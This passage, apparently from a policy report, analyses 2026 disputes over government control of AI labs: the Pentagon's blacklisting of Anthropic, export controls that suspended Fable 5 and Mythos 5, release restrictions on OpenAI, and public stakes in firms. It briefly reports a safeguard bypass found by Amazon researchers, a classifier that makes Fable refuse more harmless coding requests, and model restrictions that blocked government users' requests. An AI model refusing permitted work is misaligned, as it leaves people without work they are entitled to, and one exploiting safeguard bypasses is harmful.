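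Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over contract terms. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

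A week later, on 3 September, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). He was right about the law, because Lin had never been asked to rule on the 4713 designation, though his announcement looked like defiance of the court.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Rao, held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on AI regulation. He also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Judge Henderson dissented.

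On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic therefore enters December shut out of Pentagon work, including as a subcontractor. Lin's ruling protects its business with other agencies unless a higher court reverses it.

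### Could Anthropic have sabotaged the military?

The courts split partly because the statutes are worded differently. It is much easier to call an American company with a top-secret clearance "any person" than an "adversary", and a lab that trains its model to refuse certain tasks may be "manipulating" a product without sabotaging anything. But the two courts also interpreted much of the same evidence differently.

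Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic answered with detailed evidence that it could not. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. A new version arrives only as a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Even the two bans were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The government did not rebut this evidence and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden restrictions.

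Katsas took that risk more seriously. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, and he noted that restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In San Francisco, the government repeatedly cited an incident involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff were using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also relied on an Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor about Claude's role in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

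Katsas had a point about the technology, because nobody can fully predict what a model will refuse, and signing a contract doesn't change how a lab has trained its model. But this is true of every lab's models, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" system. Anthropic differed only in that officials did not trust it. Their evidence for distrusting it was weak, though a military buyer does not normally have to justify its distrust before it changes suppliers.

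The evidence that officials meant to punish Anthropic is much stronger for the measures of 27 February than for the narrower exclusion. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology in the orders, and the ban on commercial activity covered far more than military systems. But the lawful-use clause was already a condition of all Pentagon AI contracts in January. A lab that refused it quietly would probably have lost its contract too, though perhaps without being called a security threat.

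### Who should decide what is lawful?

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic. Voters choose the president, Congress passes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts can enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. A commander who relies on several AI systems also can't stop to check which vendor forbids which mission. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told him in December the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a ban. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If Anthropic could add restrictions whenever it liked, the military would depend on a supplier whose terms might change during a war.

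The weak point in this argument is the word "lawful". In secret military and intelligence work, the executive mostly decides what the law permits, and outsiders may not learn of its interpretation for years, as the Yahoo case showed. Anthropic worried that old laws would permit surveillance that lawmakers had never imagined. Updating those laws would be a better remedy than a vendor's ban, but until Congress does so, a ban is one of the few outside limits on such surveillance, even if a vendor is an odd body to set it.

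Anthropic's best argument is that the government can buy elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's terms, but may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for stating its views. That argument doesn't depend on who is right about surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, and Lin accepted throughout that the Pentagon was free to switch.

The government replied that ending its own contract would not be enough to remove Claude, because contractors had built the model into software that the Pentagon also uses. This is the most convincing reason for some kind of formal exclusion, but Michael's memorandum did not mention it, and Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors. Swingle also said that the Pentagon had to act too quickly to use gentler measures, which is hard to reconcile with a six-month phase-out.

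The two arguments are more compatible than the litigation suggests. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that favours the administration, backed the Pentagon in court, but he accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. A government could insist on lawful use, buy only from labs that agree to it, and remove other labs' products from its systems without calling any lab a potential saboteur.

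### What the other labs accepted

Hegseth's January order applies to any lab that sells AI services to the Pentagon, so OpenAI, Google and xAI face the same "any lawful use" clause as Anthropic. A lab that signs a new contract accepts the clause unless officials make an exception. Hegseth said that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns, but he was bargaining at the time, which makes his remark weaker evidence of what those labs think.

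OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memorandum to his staff. His description calls for some caution, because he was criticising a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss. If the layer consists of technical checks, it could restrain the military more directly than Anthropic's bans, which existed only on paper, though how much it protects anyone depends on who can change it. In that case, the Pentagon also accepted from OpenAI something close to what it said it feared from Anthropic, a restriction inside the software.

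Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers' acceptance of military contracts therefore doesn't show that the people building the models agreed with the terms.

### How much control a contract gives

The Pentagon gained more from ordinary bargaining than from its threats. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in 2025, when the main pressure was the prospect of a larger deployment, but kept the last two when Hegseth threatened it. Anthropic therefore still has the right to decide how customers may use Claude, though it lost the Pentagon as a customer for exercising that right.

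The loss could have been much larger. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. The government answered that the company was still growing in April and June, but Lin had suspended the widest measures by then, so that growth doesn't show how Anthropic would have fared under them.

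Even the narrower exclusion can discourage contractors from using Claude outside Pentagon work. They may still use it for other customers, but must keep that work separate from their defence projects. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Officials can thus achieve part of the effect of an unlawful boycott without ordering one.

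The government also has the advantage of acting faster than the courts. Agencies cut Anthropic off within hours, and nearly four weeks passed before a judge intervened. Anthropic could wait because it had enough other customers. A lab that depended on the Pentagon for 40 per cent of its revenue, like the hypothetical Tarn, might have signed on the first day, leaving a court nothing to review.

The January clause is public and applies to every AI supplier, so on its own it looks more like a strict purchasing rule than capture. The September ruling makes refusing it riskier. CCIA, a technology trade association, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of where they stand. Anthropic goes further in its petition, arguing that the ruling gives the defense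 secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That may be an overstatement, since Katsas relied partly on facts specific to Claude. But a lab's lawyers now have to warn that if the lab refuses a contract term, it could lose every Pentagon subcontract as well.

A lab has much more room to refuse the Pentagon's terms when officials badly want its model and cannot easily replace it. In April, while the designation was in force, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. The White House was discussing further collaboration with the company at about the same time.

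## Who decides whether an American AI model may be released?

No federal law requires an AI lab to get permission before it releases a model, and President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 did not create such a requirement. Ten days after he signed it, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. By the end of September, White House officials had also limited who could use a new OpenAI model and had asked labs to withhold new models from British safety testers.

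### The voluntary route

The official text of the order is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could:

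- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerously good at biology but poor at hacking would fall outside the framework. Because the tests are classified, a developer has to ask officials whether its model is covered.

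Trump's order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But officials keep the powers they already have under other laws, including export controls, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A lab that took the voluntary route would therefore have no legal protection against a compulsory order later.

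### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

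Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) takes the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort when it refused. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. There is less dispute that officials asked before imposing controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily.

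Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He told the company to apply for a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

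The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone within hours. The hypothetical lab Tarn had the same problem with its trade ministry. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness.

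Daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The models returned first to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove reported. Fable stayed under the ban until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and was back online the next day.

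Anthropic regained only some of its freedom when Lutnick withdrew the controls. It no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to a foreign partner, but the company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it was still coordinating with the government on access for other American and foreign partners.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick wrote on 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models and address them, and to work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, as Frenkel and Swanson reported in the New York Times. Anthropic described its commitments in more detail:

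- Government evaluators get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They also get to test the safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
- Anthropic quickly reports serious jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse. It also shares its threat reports before publishing them.
- It sets up teams to work on shared government priorities and provides "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
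- It works with the government and other labs toward a shared voluntary standard.

Some of this continued existing practice, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But promises a company makes while trying to get its main product back will be hard to withdraw later. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public earlier that month, and Bove noted that the risk of another shutdown could obstruct the listing. DeepSeek's planned Shanghai listing gives Beijing similar leverage.

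Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable. It blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but it also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's own testing centre had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Only Anthropic has reported this, but if the centre did find the old safeguards that strong, the order of 12 June is harder to justify.

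### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds in his letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

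Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly sends is-informed letters about sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter instead covered every foreign person, so a rule about hostile intelligence services applied to ordinary foreigners such as a Canadian accountant. Commerce also treated the model itself as controlled technology for the first time. An earlier rule, which the Biden administration issued and the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, had covered only model weights.

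The biggest legal question is whether a foreigner who uses a model receives an export. The user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked this power, although Congress sometimes passes a law only to remove doubt.

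Commerce has a stronger case for restricting foreign employees who handle the weights directly, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. For ordinary users, the government would need a more inventive argument. Rozenshtein suggested that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. He thought the legal framework was at least plausible, but the government would still have to show that Fable's safeguards were inadequate to justify a ban on all foreign use.

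Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, considers an argument based on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this, so the government could argue that providing enough answers amounts to handing over the technology. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This seems right as a reading of the existing rules but is less convincing as policy, because a rival can now collect millions of answers automatically.

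On 18 June, four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure, asking Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice steps in the 2018 Act. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Members of Congress, 2026) asks whether his department had tested other models against the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He said the department's letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, therefore had no formal chance to object.

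Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington to have the order struck down. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers. No judge ruled on the government's theory, so officials can use it again. A short ban is hard to challenge in court because it may end before a judge reaches the main question.

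### A request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one that handles science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released the model on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos. Only about 20 partners received the model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

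Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also argued that a limited launch was the best path to a wide release within weeks. But it publicly objected to the arrangement, writing that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI had shown the model to officials for a month beforehand and, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), had not expected such severe restrictions.

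OpenAI was deciding how to answer while Anthropic's models were still offline, and Lutnick met Altman two days before the launch. There is no evidence that Lutnick threatened him. Kessler was more explicit in July, when a congressman asked him what would make the next lab come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the June order's pathway. This comes close to the compulsory system that the order disclaims, because a lab may decline to show the government its model but has to expect that officials could then restrict the release.

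### A framework that outsiders can't read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it. Technology companies discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August. After the meeting, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that it would exempt lower-cost open models, whose weights anyone can download.

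Officials have a fair reason to keep the cyber tests secret, because a published test could show attackers what to look for and labs what to train for. That reason doesn't apply to basic matters such as which companies the framework covers, how long a review lasts and how a lab can object. In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups called for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) complains that large companies had seen the rules while open-source developers had mostly been left out. Start-ups can't plan for a review if only their larger competitors know its terms.

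The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the National Cyber Director's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### British testers wait their turn

Leading labs have voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, test their models before release. On 24 September Politico reported that the US National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic appears to have complied, since *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that it did not give the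 institute its Mythos 5.1 model. Neither lab has publicly objected.

A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make American models secure before the labs shared them with partners. The official defended the request "because they're American companies" and called it existing policy for every new frontier model. Any such policy must have been looser in the spring, when the British institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch.

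If American agencies test quickly and then let the British institute test, the request causes little more than a delay. With a longer wait, a lab would not get a second opinion in time to act on it. That opinion is valuable partly because the British institute has about eight times the annual budget of the US testing centre. The NSA and other agencies have much larger resources, but they don't normally publish what they find.

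### Who runs the American tests?

The US testing centre is part of the Commerce Department. It is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kessler told Congress in July that the government makes "its own independent assessments" of frontier models, and that the department does this work at the centre.

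*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, is less reassuring. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August.

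Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Appointees could also exaggerate a weakness in the model of a lab they disliked. Defenders think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, which it needs. Nobody has produced evidence that the White House altered a test result, but without published reports, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it did.

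Two other changes in November moved release decisions closer to the White House and the intelligence agencies. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that a new White House group on AI had left out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Trump's June order had given that agency a part in designing the framework and setting the threshold for covered models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported that Clayton, the administration's intelligence chief, then took temporary charge of the National Cyber Director's office while the nominee awaited Senate confirmation. The requests to OpenAI and about the British institute had come from that office.

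### Regulation in the making, or improvised control?

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | British access to new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 to 30 June | Late June | Reported in September |
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices | National Cyber Director's office |
| Form | Binding letter to one company | Request | Request |
| The lab's response | Objected and complied | Complied, but objected to a lasting arrangement | Anthropic appears to have complied |
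| Court ruling | None | None | None |

The government's case is that it faced a new kind of risk and used the tools it had. Drafting a general rule takes months, and Commerce officials believed that a model already on sale could help attackers. Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, and he expects the government to develop more rules for frontier releases. There is some precedent for this sequence, since is-informed letters about chips have often come before public restrictions. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce could still publish a control that sets technical thresholds for every developer.

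Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set the process. It objected to the evidence and to the lack of a general standard, and warned that applying the same test to every lab would stop nearly all new releases. The government could answer that the same weakness matters more in a more capable model. But Anthropic later reported that several weaker models it tested, including a Chinese one, could do what had alarmed officials. The government has not published a rebuttal.

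Some critics suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness, and called it "cartoonish" either way. Others blamed the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quoted the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

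The request to OpenAI suggests that revenge was not the whole explanation, because officials restricted OpenAI without having a comparable quarrel with it. They still treated the two labs very differently, but Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable could explain that as easily as the Pentagon dispute could. R Street Institute objects more generally that export controls work only where there are physical goods to track. Anthropic's shutdown shows that the controls can stop a model that runs on one company's servers, but they would do little against a model whose weights are already public.

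Improvisation was understandable in June, when the agencies had had only ten days to work on the framework, but it is harder to excuse now that the framework is finished. Outsiders can't read it, and the administration's testing centre has become less open since the summer. General rules may still follow. So far, though, officials have made the process more regular without making it public or open to challenge, so it looks much more like control by private order than like regulation.

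The state has probably taken control of who gets the most capable models first. Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to restrictions on their releases but complied. Officials have less control over whether a model is released at all. They delayed Fable and narrowed the launch of GPT-5.6, but there is no public case of them permanently blocking a model that a lab wanted to release.

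## What control does a government gain as a shareholder, funder or supplier?

The US government owns nearly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, but it has promised to vote those shares as Intel's board recommends. It holds only one share in U.S. Steel, and that share pays no dividend, but officials kept an Illinois steel plant open by threatening to use it. These deals are the closest American precedents for the public stakes in AI labs that OpenAI and the White House discussed in 2026.

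### Why the size of a stake says little

A share is a bundle of rights that a company can sell separately. An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a claim on profits. An investor may also negotiate a board seat, a veto over particular decisions, or information rights, which let it see plans and accounts that other shareholders don't.

Suppose a steelmaker worth $10 billion wants to close a plant that loses $60 million a year. If the government owns 5 per cent of the company in non-voting shares, its stake is worth $500 million, but it can't stop the closure. As an investor, it should welcome the closure, since its share of the savings is $3 million a year. Now suppose the government instead owns one golden share, which has no market value but carries a veto over plant closures. It can keep the plant open for as long as it likes, and the other owners bear the entire loss of $60 million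 a year. It could also let the plant close in return for something the veto doesn't cover, such as a new factory elsewhere.

This golden share gives the state no direct say over the company's prices, products or chief executive, so its power depends on which decisions the veto covers. In an AI lab, a veto over releases would give the state one of the most important decision rights, but it would gain no control over releases if it could only stop the lab from moving its headquarters abroad.

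How much influence a shareholder's votes bring depends on who holds the rest. A 5 per cent stake can settle a close vote in a company with many small shareholders, but the Chinese state fund that holds shares in DeepSeek can't outvote the founder. A small stake can also bring influence beyond its votes, as at ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, where 1 per cent came with a board seat.

### The Intel stake

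In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take up to 433 million Intel shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, in connection with $8.9 billion of federal payments. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the department must support the board's nominees and proposals. It may vote freely only in a few cases, such as on a proposal that would break the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. According to an Intel press release, the department has no board seat or information rights.

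This is much less formal control than the Chinese state has at ByteDance's subsidiary, but the stake still affects who runs Intel. The company's managers can count on nearly a tenth of the shares in any contested vote, and Intel warned that this would reduce other shareholders' influence.

The government also received warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price. They cover another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, and the government can use them only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent within five years. Intel may still sell the business, but the sale would give the government a profit at the other shareholders' expense. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that Intel's share price had risen nearly 400 per cent since the deal, which makes this penalty much larger. At $100 a share, the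 warrants would be worth about $19 billion.

Trump had influence over Intel before the government owned any of it. About two weeks before the deal, he publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over past investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump at the White House and kept his job.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Golden shares usually date from privatisations. Britain has one in the defence company BAE Systems and France has one in Thales, but they are rare in the United States, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The U.S. government got its golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of approving the company's takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel for about $14 billion. President Biden had blocked the purchase, and Trump had at first promised to do the same.

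Nippon Steel's *Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025) lists the rights that came with the share. The government appoints one director. The president or his designee must consent before U.S. Steel moves its headquarters, transfers production or jobs abroad, cuts its promised investment, or buys a significant American competitor. Certain plant closures also require consent, though ordinary temporary stoppages don't. The share carries no other vote and no dividends, and the government can't transfer it.

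The company's charter gives these consent rights to Donald J. Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House said the share belongs to whoever is president, but the charter wording quoted in Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) clearly singles him out. The full security agreement behind the share was not public when the deal closed.

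The first known test of the golden share came within three months. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would stop in November, though it would keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned the chief executive and said that he wouldn't allow the shutdown and that Trump would use the golden share, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Paoli's *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (2025). AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025) reports that the company reversed its decision on 19 September and promised to supply the plant with steel slabs "indefinitely".

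At Granite City, the veto mattered more than the power to appoint a director, although a lawyer whom S&P Global interviewed at the time of the takeover had expected the share to be "just" a means of appointing one. Trump did not name a director until 20 November, two months after the plant's reprieve, when he chose a Commerce Department lawyer in his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025). He designated William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, to exercise the veto. Kimmitt's agency also investigates whether foreign steelmakers are selling in America at unfairly low prices, so he both oversees U.S. Steel and helps decide how much protection it gets from its competitors.

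### The talks about AI labs

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake in OpenAI to Trump in early 2025, according to The Statesman's *Why the US government could soon own stock*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. The idea got little attention until June, when Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies in a public fund.

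Trump took up the general idea on 5 June, telling reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies. Trump thought he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). That morning, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

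On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5 per cent of the company. In *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, Deutscher (2026) calculated that this stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. OpenAI wanted other labs to give up similar stakes. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were "very preliminary", and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic thought the offer was meant to win favour with the administration. The White House was still deciding how widely OpenAI could release its newest models, which supports that suspicion. But Altman had been promoting the idea for more than a year, so it can't have come from the dispute over releases.

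Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House, according to a Reuters source cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). In a June essay, Amodei suggested other ways to share the gains: taxing the relevant companies, raising the tax on capital gains, or giving everyone a capital account.

| Holding | Share of the firm | Votes | Special rights |
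|---|---|---|---|
| Intel (2025) | 9.9% | With the board, with few exceptions | Warrants if Intel gives up control of its manufacturing |
| U.S. Steel (2025) | One golden share, no dividends | None | One director and a list of vetoes |
| OpenAI's proposal (2026) | 5% | Not public | Not public |
| Sanders' bill (2026) | 50% | Full | Seats on company boards |

OpenAI's proposal would probably need an act of Congress, since the Intel deal relied on a chip-subsidy law that doesn't cover AI labs. Even if the shares carried votes, a 5 per cent stake would give the government little formal power, because a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Trump was still undecided in October, and no agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic has become public.

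### Gulf investors

Foreign governments already own parts of the American labs through companies closely tied to them. The most active investor is MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that the state fund Mubadala and the AI firm G42 founded in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, chairs both MGX and G42. In Saudi Arabia, the state's Public Investment Fund set up the AI company Humain in 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman.

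MGX invested in OpenAI and xAI in 2024 and helped lead a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Humain put $3 billion into xAI the same month and ended up with shares in SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. G42's main link to a lab is Stargate UAE, a data centre complex it is building in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI plans to use.

These investments seem to carry few formal rights. No Gulf investor is publicly known to have a board seat or a veto at OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2024, Mubadala bought about $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. American law encourages such terms, because a federal committee can review even a small foreign stake in a sensitive technology company if the stake brings a board seat or access to technical secrets.

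But an investor without votes can still have influence if the lab needs its money again. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei explained why Anthropic would seek Gulf investment after all. He acknowledged that the implicit promise of money in later rounds would give these investors some soft power and make their requests harder to refuse. He planned to take as much money as Anthropic could get without conditions, and to hold firm if investors later asked for conditions. Nobody outside the company can tell whether they have asked.

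A large customer may have influence over a company even without voting shares, as G42's relationship with Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, illustrates. According to Cerebras's 2024 listing documents, G42 agreed to take only non-voting shares while a federal review of its investment was under way. Yet G42 had provided 87 per cent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of that year.

### Land, power, chips and credit

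A government can gain more leverage over an AI lab by controlling what its data centres need than by owning a small stake. Other shareholders can outvote a small stake, but the lab can't quickly replace a data centre. Large training sites need land, permits and as much electricity as a city, and governments own or license much of this. In Abu Dhabi, the state controls the power supply, and its national security adviser chairs the company building OpenAI's site. If OpenAI and the state had a dispute, OpenAI could move its model elsewhere fairly easily, but it would lose the site's computing capacity.

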